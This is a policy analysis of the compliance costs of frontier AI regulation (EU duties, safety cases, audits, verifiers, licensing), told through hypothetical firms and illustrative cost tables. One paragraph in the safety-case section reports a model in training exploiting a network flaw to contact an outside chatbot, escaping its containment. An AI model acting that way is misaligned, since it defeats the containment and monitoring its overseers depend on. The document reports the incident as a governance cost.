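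Nobody can estimate what the standards would cost until officials write them. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. The delay gives developers time to prepare, but models will change a great deal in that time, so standards based on today's models could be out of date when they take effect.

The cost of hosting the evaluators is easier to estimate. Suppose the government paid the evaluators' salaries, and a company needed four full-time employees to give them secure access, computing and technical help. At $200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each, those employees would cost $1.6 million a year. That would be 0.03% of A's revenue and 8% of B's, or 0.3% of B's annual spending. C would pay nothing if the draft defined a frontier model much as existing American laws do.

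The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing models. This power could matter more to B than any of these costs. If the limit applied to each company's improvement over its own last model, B could never catch up with A. If it applied only to models more capable than the best already available, B could advance freely until it caught up with A, and A would bear most of the burden.

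### What the EU duties might cost A, B and C

The following figures are guesses at how much the EU duties would add to each company's costs in the first year. They are based on the assumptions that all three companies sell in Europe and follow the Code, that A already meets the American state laws and has a mature safety team, and that B has neither a full framework nor much security. A releases four models, B two and C one. The figure for outside evaluation uses The Future Society's allowance of about €410,000 for a model at 10^26 FLOP, with A paying for one extra evaluation and B for two.

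| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | $150,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Copyright policy and complaints | $400,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Summary of training content | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Representative in the EU | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Framework and model reports | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Risk assessment and internal testing | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $0 |
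| Outside evaluation | $440,000 | $880,000 | $0 |
| Security for model weights | $500,000 | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| Incident reporting and governance | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Total | $3,190,000 | $8,060,000 | $300,000 |

Compliance costs total 0.06% of revenue for A, 1% for C and 40% for B. B's costs are 1.6% of its annual spending. B also pays two and a half times as much as A in absolute terms, because A had already done most of the required work. The Code reinforces this advantage. Soder and Prović note that its safety framework mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, so those two companies had the least to change.

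The gap between Europe and America is even wider. Complying with the European rules would cost B about 35 times the $230,000 estimated earlier for the American state laws, which put B in their lightest tier. Much of the difference is security, which a sensible company would pay for anyway to protect a $1.5 billion asset from theft. Excluding security, B's cost is about $5 million, or 1% of its spending. That is unlikely to stop a well-funded entrant, though it would hurt one whose investors were losing patience.

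### When a clear rule is cheaper for a small firm

A fixed rule adds the cost of measures the developer would not have chosen and of adapting when the rule changes. A flexible duty adds the cost of deciding and justifying what is enough, plus the risk that the regulator disagrees. The rule is cheaper if

unneeded measures + adapting to changes < deciding and justifying + expected cost of rejection.

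The next table applies this to two duties, again with invented yearly figures. C's expected cost of rejection is based on an assumed 3% chance of losing $1 million.

| | C: documentation | B: safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded measures | $15,000 | $900,000 |
| Adapting to changes | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| **Extra cost of a fixed rule** | **$25,000** | **$1,100,000** |
| Deciding and justifying | $60,000 | $400,000 |
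| Expected cost of rejection | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| **Extra cost of a flexible duty** | **$90,000** | **$600,000** |

A standard form saves C $65,000 a year, because it lowers C's legal fees and requires mostly information that C would have recorded anyway. A fixed testing protocol costs B an extra $500,000, because B wastes time and computing on tests that do not suit its model.

Deciding which measures to take and justifying them is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of unneeded measures, such as testing, often grows with the size of the model. A clear rule can therefore lower the fixed cost that puts small firms at a disadvantage, even if it raises the industry's total cost. It does the opposite when the required measure is itself a large fixed cost, such as a round-the-clock security team, because B would need as many night shifts as A.

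Legislators can get some of both benefits by making the rule optional. Developers that follow it are safe from penalties, but they may use a better method instead, so each can choose the cheaper option. The EU's Code comes close to this, but it doesn't legally guarantee signatories that protection, and a small firm that departs from it has to persuade a regulator with few staff. If the EU added that guarantee and set a deadline for the AI Office to answer developers that propose alternatives, the option would be worth more to B and C than to A, which can already afford to argue its case.

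## Safety case mandates and outside verification

A small firm that departs from the EU's Code has to persuade a regulator that its own method is good enough. A safety case mandate would put every developer in that position, because the law would specify the outcome but not the method. B, the hypothetical entrant, could skip tests that did not suit its model, but it would have to explain why the remaining evidence showed the model was safe.

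A mandate does not have to give anyone the power to block a release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also describes lighter versions, in which developers might send their cases to a regulator only for information, or a regulator might use a case after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent. No law yet requires a full safety case for a frontier model, so nobody has measured what compliance would cost. The EU's Code comes closest to requiring one, with a model report in which the developer sets out its argument and evidence.

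### The work involved

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that anyone with a free account can use. The developer first describes the model, its safeguards and who will have access. It then defines "safe" as a less than one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It argues that the model is not capable of causing such harm. To support this, the developer asks experts which capabilities would make a catastrophe possible, tests the model for them, hires outsiders to attack it, and forecasts how much the model might improve after release with better tools and prompts.

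The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Even a developer that has run the best available tests has to explain why passing them makes the model safe enough.

Testing alone can't prove that a model meets a target as strict as a one-in-ten-million annual risk of catastrophe. Even if each trial could reproduce a year of real use, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a catastrophe to be 95% confident. The developer therefore has to argue from what the model is unable to do, and people who can make that argument well are scarce and expensive.

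| Task | How the cost behaves | What the next case can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system and its use | Mostly fixed | Most of the description |
| State the safety claim | Fixed | Nearly everything |
| Build the argument | Fixed for weak models; jumps when a model becomes dangerous | The structure, if the same kind of argument still works |
| Gather evidence | Grows with capability | Test tasks and software, but few of the results |
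| Have it challenged | Grows with the length and novelty of the argument | The reviewers' knowledge of the company |
| Update it | Grows with the number of changes | Whatever the change does not affect |

Buhl and colleagues divide the added cost into risk management, much of which a careful developer already pays for, and documentation.

The amount of risk management considered sufficient depends on the reviewer. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that frontier companies should use a method from safety engineering to look for hazards more systematically. He also calls for more research into what this would cost. If a regulator adopted his standard, the tasks in the table would stay the same, but several would take longer.

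### Short arguments for weak models

The sketch uses an *inability argument*, in which the developer shows that the model would be harmless even without safeguards. This suits a weak model because the developer does not have to show that its safeguards work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a reusable version for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model might help an attacker, turns each into test tasks, and connects the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable.

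Once a model can do the dangerous tasks, that argument fails, and the developer must show that its safeguards will hold against determined users or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to establish this reliably for much more dangerous systems. Making a convincing case for the most capable models therefore includes paying for research that may not succeed.

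A safety case for a strong model can require a lot of organisation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

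According to 卜's article for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's safety case must cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behavior. Another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, has a veto. Compliance costs are likely to rise and training to take longer, according to the article.

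OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, covers models from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own behavior once customers have it. The evidence for one stage is therefore not sufficient for the next.

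An incident in the same report shows what an update can cost. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. If B had to stop work for 11 days on 20,000 chips rented at $2 per hour each, and couldn't find other work for them, it would pay about $10.6 million for idle hardware, far more than it would spend on rewriting the document.

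### Comparison with oil, nuclear power and rail

Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s. Critics at the time argued that design rules did not make companies think about safety as a whole. In several of these industries, a regulator must accept the safety case before a company may build or operate. Britain's Ministry of Defence asks for a safety case with all the equipment it buys.

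Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Some critics say safety cases create false confidence because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Long use in other industries therefore shows that companies can operate under the requirement, but it is weaker evidence that the safety benefits justify the cost.

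Prices from those industries would be a poor guide to prices in AI, mainly because AI models change much more often. A British offshore operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that AI developers change their models' weights almost weekly.

Suppose an oil platform and an AI model each need a safety case that costs $3 million. If the platform operates for 25 years and its case needs four reviews at $500,000 each, the total is $5 million, or an average of $200,000 a year. If the model is on sale for one year and its case needs four updates at $250,000 each, the total is $4 million for that year, or 20 times the platform's annual cost. Even if the developer could reuse half the work from its previous model, the annual cost would be 10 times the platform's.

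A developer can avoid rewriting the safety case every week by building in a margin. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. The case remains valid until the model exceeds those limits. But a wider margin makes the original claim harder to prove, since the developer must show that a more capable model than its current one would also be safe. Such a margin would not have helped with the September incident, because the flaw was in the network.

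The evidence also differs, because engineers can often use standard designs and records of how parts fail, while frontier models are new, varied and poorly understood. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases about whether AI systems are aligned with their developers' intentions borrow the name and rationale of established practice but differ significantly from it. An engineer with years of experience on offshore safety cases would still have a lot to learn before writing one for B.

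### Whether safety cases favour small developers

Supporters can argue that safety cases are fairer to small firms than a fixed list of tests, because a harmless model needs only a short argument. Opponents can reply that they favor companies with specialist staff and earlier cases to copy. The invented figures below reflect both effects and exclude outside review. Company A has mature safety procedures, Company B is writing its first cases, and Company C is using a public template for a weak model.

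| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the year | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| First safety case | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Each later case | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | None |
| Total for the year | $5,000,000 | $4,500,000 | $300,000 |
| Average per model | $1,250,000 | $2,250,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.1% | 22.5% | 1% |

B pays 1.8 times as much per model as A, though B's total is only 0.9% of its annual spending. B also has less choice about who writes the dissenting report. A can ask a second team to do it, but B may have only a few people who understand the model well enough, all of whom helped build it.

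C can use the short inability argument, but the American frontier laws do not cover C. They cover the entrant B, whose model may be too capable for that argument. The benefit to small developers would matter more if legislators wanted to lower the threshold, for example to include cheap models with dangerous abilities. They could then require a brief safety case from C without requiring everything they require from A.

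Even a brief safety case needs honest testing, because a model can fail a task it is capable of if its developer prompts it badly. Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases often cost developers more than fixed rules and give them less legal certainty, but they expect the few, comparatively rich companies at the frontier to cope. As with the EU's flexible duties, A is better able to do so than B.

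### Audits and licensed verifiers

Someone other than the developer usually has to check the developer's work. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act uses two kinds of outside review for its two upper tiers.

Under the bill, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. They publish a redacted report and send it to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and says the auditor needs only basic competence.

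Very large developers must also retain an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), an outside body that the Commerce Department licenses. The IVO judges whether the developer's safety practices are adequate and has access to unredacted records at any time. It reports to the developer and the department every six months. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

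King compares the annual audit to a professor checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the IVO's work to judging the student's reasoning. Judging the reasoning is much harder, and the bill's standard adds to the difficulty. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to assess a new model's benefits as well as its dangers, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

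Published cost figures, such as The Future Society's allowance for outside evaluation and METR's token bill, are of limited help because they cover narrower tasks. The next table is a guess at annual costs, assuming rates of $400 an hour for outside specialists and $200 for the developer's own staff.

| | Annual audit | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists | 1,000 hours: $400,000 | 12,000 hours: $4,800,000 |
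| Developer's staff | 1,000 hours: $200,000 | 8,000 hours: $1,600,000 |
| Computing for tests | $0 | $800,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $7,200,000 |

A would need both, which would cost it $7.8 million, or 0.16% of its revenue. That is about three and a half times what the three state transparency laws cost it before audits. The audit that Illinois will require from 2028 resembles the cheaper of the two, so it would raise A's cost of complying with state laws from $2.2 million to about $2.8 million. B would need neither until it entered the large tier. The annual audit would then cost it $600,000, or 3% of its present revenue.

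*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance for outside assessments, so an audit's price is hard to interpret without knowing how deeply the auditor looked. If a bill requires "an audit" without specifying the level of assurance, someone else will determine much of the cost.

### The White House accord

Six companies have voluntarily agreed to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which appears in its place in later reports. The signatories promised stronger internal controls, independent assessment and review by a committee of the board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House,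 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports no mechanism for enforcing it.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by the end of the year each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the board reviews by then.

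The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A signatory could keep its promise by signing a small contract on December 31, so legislators can learn little from the accord about what a serious audit costs. But because of the accord, six of the richest companies in the industry are looking for auditors in the same month.

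### How a shortage could affect later entrants

Few organisations have much experience assessing frontier models from the inside. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four for a pilot in which outsiders work on its premises: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Goodfire, which studies their internal workings; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Redwood Research, another non-profit, also investigated the Hugging Face hack. Others do related work, and accounting or security firms could probably manage a simple compliance audit. But no IVO holds a federal licence, because Congress has not passed the bill that would create such licences.

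Suppose ten teams are qualified and each can serve one developer at a time. The six signatories hire six of them, and two more have conflicts of interest, perhaps because their staff recently worked for a developer. If B and two other entrants then need auditors, three firms are bidding for two teams. If the fee doubled from $400,000 to $800,000, the increase would cost B 2% of its revenue. The same increase would cost A less than 0.01% of its revenue, and A would avoid it entirely if it had a long contract at the old price.

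Incumbents have other advantages with auditors. An audit team that has worked with an incumbent for a year already knows its systems, while a new entrant would have to pay the same team to learn its systems from scratch. Auditors are also likely to serve desirable clients first.

The delay could hurt B more than the fee. The July bill allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If B entered the large tier and couldn't find an auditor until a month after its 90-day deadline, it could in theory owe $30 million, more than its annual revenue. A court might well excuse a firm that had tried in good faith, but B's investors couldn't count on that. A simple amendment would let the department extend the deadline when no qualified auditor is available.

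Supporters of the bill expect the supply of verifiers to grow. King thinks the field would attract engineers from AI companies, insurance experts and staff from government safety institutes, and that verifiers would compete on quality and price. High fees should bring in new firms, but this may take several years, and the rules that keep auditors independent will slow it down. OpenAI's pilot has cooling-off periods, and a long ban on auditing former employers would exclude some of the people who know frontier systems best.

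The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialised work. This would help a new verifier that lacked, say, an expert in biological weapons, but if every verifier depended on the same few experts, those experts would remain the bottleneck. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the IVO market, so legislators would at least find out if entrants were struggling to hire.

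More competition may also produce weaker audits. King argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Because developers choose and pay their verifiers, they may also avoid strict ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and on alternatives to them. Under FRONTIER, the main protection is that the department can revoke a verifier's licence for biased or shoddy work, which requires officials who can recognise such work.

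Ball proposes a voluntary system in which certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. A firm could decline certification if it cost too much. But if auditors were scarce, the newest firms would probably be the ones left uncertified, and lawsuits over customers' misuse could ruin them while their certified competitors were protected.

### Shared templates and public testing

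Templates reduce the cost of documentation, most of which is fixed. C could take the structure of its argument from the published cyber template and spend its money on testing the model. One document can also serve more than one regulator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU's AI Act by using "systemic" risk for the risks that either law addresses. B could copy that approach without adopting OpenAI's safeguards.

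A developer can copy only some parts of another developer's safety case. An argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm (an inability argument) has much the same structure for any weak model, but an argument about safeguards depends on the particular system and its users. If one developer borrowed another's account of why its monitoring works, a hurried reviewer might accept a well-written case that did not fit the borrower's model. A regulator can discourage such copying by publishing examples of rejected cases alongside accepted ones.

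Public testing could save more, because gathering evidence costs more than writing it up. King wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop shared test methods for government and industry, and notes that an earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre until 2029. If the centre spent $5 million on tests that ten developers would otherwise each spend $1 million to build, the country would save $5 million. B would save as much as A, but the money would matter far more to B. The centre would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly so that developers could not train their models to pass.

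Governments could also hire auditors and assign them to companies, using a fund that developers pay into. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for part of the cost of regulation. If every covered developer paid 0.02% of its revenue into the fund, A would pay $1 million a year and B $4,000. Auditors would no longer depend on getting work from the companies they assess, and A could not outbid B for the best auditors.

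## Licensing and approval before release

A developer can usually keep working while it writes a safety case or hosts an auditor, but under licensing it has to stop at some point and wait for an authority's permission. For B, the hypothetical entrant with a single frontier model, the wait could cost much more than preparing all the documents it submits.

### What the permission covers

| Permission | What the authority judges | When the developer waits | What sits idle |
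|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the firm | Staff, security and procedures | Once, before it starts frontier work | A new firm's plans |
| Permission to train | The planned training run | Before each large run | Chips it has reserved |
| Approval of a release | The finished model | Before each release | The whole investment in the model |

A licence for the firm works like a bank charter. The incumbent, A, would pay for it once and use it for every model, so nearly all the cost is fixed. If the law let existing developers carry on while they applied, A would face no delay, but a newcomer could not start until it was licensed. The licence is also weak evidence that any one model is safe, since a well-run company can still train a dangerous one.

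An authority that licenses training must decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, so it can judge only the developer's plan, including how the developer would prevent theft of the weights. The cost of waiting for approval depends on when the developer applies. If it had already rented 20,000 chips at $2 per hour each, a 30-day wait would cost it $28.8 million in idle hardware. It could avoid this by applying before the rental began, but it would then have to settle its plans months ahead.

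If each release needs approval, the authority can examine the finished model, perhaps with a safety case as evidence. But by then B has spent nearly all the money it needed to build the model. The law also has to define what counts as a new release. If every minor update counted, a developer would have to wait for approval each time.

A power to block a release is less restrictive than any of these, because a developer can release its model if officials do nothing, whereas a developer that needs a licence must wait for them to grant it.

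### Proposals since 2023

Two months after Sam Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made a fuller case for it in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. A regulator would grant the licence if the developer met a set of safety standards, which experts had yet to write. The paper set no time limit for the decision. They would exempt less capable models, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified.

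The paper also warns against conditions on development that burden new entrants too heavily, and suggests that governments could subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. Such a subsidy might pay for B's paperwork, but B would still have to pay its staff while it waited.

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a licence for the firm. Under their one-page framework, an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. A company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework set no deadline. It also had no size threshold, so even C, the small company, might have needed a licence.

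The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, would put oversight in the Department of Energy instead. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the 2025 bill would require the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to join a testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers would have to comply before they could deploy the model or publish its weights. The same rules would apply to every developer above the threshold, and developers whose models are all below it would be exempt.

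As Biometric Update describes it, the bill requires developers to cooperate with testing but sets no minimum score, so a developer that cooperated could apparently release a model that had done badly. The department would have 90 days to start the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or even nationalisation. The article mentions no limit on how long officials could spend testing one model. If developers had to wait for the results before release, the bill would work much like a licensing requirement with no deadline for officials to decide.

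The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. That would use up B's annual revenue in 20 days, but A earns about $13.7 million a day and would lose only 7% of it. A flat fine therefore deters A much less, and A might even choose to pay it if a new model were profitable enough.

By autumn 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, which would help protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but B might run out of money before a judge ruled.

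Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a review body in 2026 with an exemption for startups and academia. Whether B qualified would depend on how the exemption defined a startup, since B looks like one by sales but like a major developer by spending.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, is the most complete licensing proposal now before Congress. Developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and the system would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), as Hashim and colleagues report. B might therefore have to wait first for a scarce verifier and then for the regulator.

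Judging the MONITOR Act requires checking its text for the safety test, the regulator's time limit, what happens if that time runs out and, just as important, the exemptions. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for the law to require independent monitors at all companies. This suggests that Schiff has little enthusiasm for exempting entrants, though he was writing about monitors, not licences. If the bill used the 10^26 threshold with no revenue test, B would need the same approval as A.

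### The current American review

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The current system is officially voluntary. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government vet the most advanced models before release if their developers agree (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026).

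The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and works with officials to choose those partners. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but the order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes.

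Events that month looked much less voluntary. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them because Trump had barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer version, was still unavailable after two weeks. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, and said this should not become the long-term default. These details come from AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

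In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies, according to the reprint *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both statements could be accurate, because a government that never formally approves a release can still control it if developers expect trouble for proceeding without its agreement.

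A company outside this circle would find it hard to learn the rules. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be independent. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had a say over the centre's staff, who informally answered to a White House office.

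Representative Lori Trahan complained in June that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection concerns fairness as well as safety. A has lobbyists and government contacts, while B may not know whom to call. The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable offline.

A licensing law would make approval compulsory, but it could also give B a published test, a deadline and a right of appeal. MONITOR would be a burden on B compared with having no review, though it might be better for B than the present system if B's next model was likely to attract the government's attention anyway.

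### What a wait costs

Suppose B finishes its model and then waits three months for approval while spending $40 million a month. During the wait, it spends $120 million, or 8% of its $1.5 billion three-year budget, and can't sell its only frontier model. A may also have to wait to release its newest model, but it keeps selling its earlier ones.

Of the $120 million, B loses only what it pays for people and chips that can do nothing useful until the release. An engineer whose job is to improve the model from customers' feedback, for example, has no feedback to work with. If B's researchers spend those months building the next model, the money spent on them isn't lost, because B gets something for it and would have spent it anyway.

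B also misses sales, which the $120 million does not include. The next table assumes that these sales would have brought in $5 million a month after the cost of serving customers, and that the customers do not come back later.

| How much of B's spending is useless during the wait | Wasted spending | Missed sales | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| A quarter | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million |
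| All | $120 million | $15 million | $135 million |

Even the lowest total is nearly twice the $8 million that the EU's duties might cost B in a year. The middle total is about 200 times the $230,000 estimated for the American state laws. Licensing could leave B far worse off than another regime would, even if the paperwork for both cost the same.

B also needs the full $120 million in cash, however usefully it spends the money. If it had only $100 million and investors would not provide more until the model was on sale, it would fail before the third month ended.

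A could lose more dollars than B. If A's new model would have raised its revenue by 5%, A would lose about $63 million in sales from a three-month delay. But that is only 1.25% of A's annual revenue, while a $45 million loss is more than twice B's annual revenue.

A wait for approval also shortens the time in which a model is worth buying. If competitors would overtake B's model a year after it was ready, a three-month wait removes a quarter of the time B has to sell it. The damage is smaller if those competitors face the same wait, because their better models will also arrive late, and greater if they are foreign or exempt, or released their models before the law took effect.

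*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, warns companies that depend on frontier models that even the 30-day window could delay their access to new capabilities. These customers would pay nothing to comply, so the harm to them would not appear in a developer's budget.

### When the pioneer waits longest

A and B might wait different lengths of time for approval. Evidence from medicine suggests that the first company to bring a new kind of product to a regulator can face the slowest review, which would sometimes put A at a disadvantage instead of B.

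Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve high-risk medical devices, over a period that an earlier summary with the same title gives as 1977 to 2007. In each new product category, such as coronary stents or silicone breast implants, she compared the first company to enter with the second. The first spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process. Those figures imply an average of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the second.

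By Stern's rough calculation, such a delay costs a company at least 7% of what it spends to develop a high-risk device and bring it to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* also reports that the delay took up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference in approval times, and guidance mattered more. Approvals came 2.8 to 6.6 months sooner when the FDA had published guidance for that type of device, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. The pioneers seem to have waited partly because officials were still working out what evidence to ask for, and later applicants benefited from that work.

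Earlier research found that drug regulation favours early movers. Stern points out that drugs are fairly uniform and have decades of regulation behind them, while medical devices vary much more. Frontier models are more like devices, since they differ widely and regulators have no settled way to evaluate them.

Suppose developer A applies with the first model that can carry out some dangerous task, and officials devise their tests while reviewing it. Developer B applies later with a similar model. If B waited three months for approval, A would have waited about four months by Stern's ratio. Licensing would then slow the leader and make the follower's application easier.

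But B would lose this advantage if it submitted something new, such as a model trained by a method that officials had never examined. Stern found that going first was harder on smaller firms. An entrant often needs a new approach to compete at all, so regulators may treat it as a pioneer even when A has the stronger model. Officials may also face new abilities every few months, so what they learned from A could be out of date by the time B applied.

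Regulatory review can keep small companies out even when they are following a pioneer. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied occasions when the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of device but not others. Looser rules led to more and better inventions, especially from smaller firms with less regulatory experience. More companies entered, and prices fell for procedures that used those devices. Since these device types were already established, the extra wait that pioneers face cannot be the main explanation, and the ordinary approval process had been holding small firms back.

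Both studies concern medical products, whose harms usually fall on one patient at a time. They are useful evidence about how approval affects competition, but they aren't enough to determine whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks for an AI model that might help cause a catastrophe.

### Making the wait shorter

A deadline limits how much a developer can lose. The May draft of Trump's order allowed a review window of up to 90 days, and the final version cut it to 30. If B's model was otherwise ready for sale, the shorter window would reduce B's spending before the first sale from $120 million to $40 million. It would save nothing if B had planned three months of its own testing that could run during the review.

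The law also has to specify what happens when the evaluator misses the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a framework in which a government evaluation is compulsory but the evaluator cannot block deployment, and the developer may release the model if the evaluation is not finished in time. The institute observes that such a requirement is only as effective as the evaluator's capacity allows. Under a strict licence, a shortage of capacity delays the developer instead. If officials can review two models a month but receive three, 12 models will be waiting after a year, and the next applicant will wait six months.

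Automatic release at the deadline protects B from that queue, but it could release a dangerous model because officials found it hard to assess. A legislator could allow automatic release only for models that show no dangerous ability in an initial test, and let officials extend the review of other models for a fixed time if they give written reasons. More reviewers would help in either case.

Provisional approval lets a developer begin with a limited release, similar to OpenAI's June release to about 20 customers, while the review continues. This would give B some revenue and evidence about how people use the model. But a list of approved customers could favour A if officials chose large organisations that already bought from A. A limit on the number of users would do less harm, because B could find its own customers. Either limit works only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

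Incident reporting would make provisional approval safer. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, argued that pre-deployment testing is important but not enough, and wanted reports of what goes wrong after release. A regulator that received these reports could accept a shorter review and still withdraw permission if the model proved dangerous.

Fast tracks shorten the review for selected products. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, identified 27 devices that the FDA approved through its priority review between January 2006 and August 2013. Their main clinical trials had a median length of three years, so a quicker review could save only part of the time needed to reach patients. A developer can test an AI model much faster, so the regulator's queue could be a larger share of the delay and a fast track could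 save more of it.

A track's entry condition determines which developers benefit. A track for companies with good safety records would help A, because B has no record yet. A track for models no more capable than those already approved would help B catch up, and officials could reuse tests from the earlier reviews. They would still have to check B's safeguards, since two equally capable models can differ in how easily users can misuse them.

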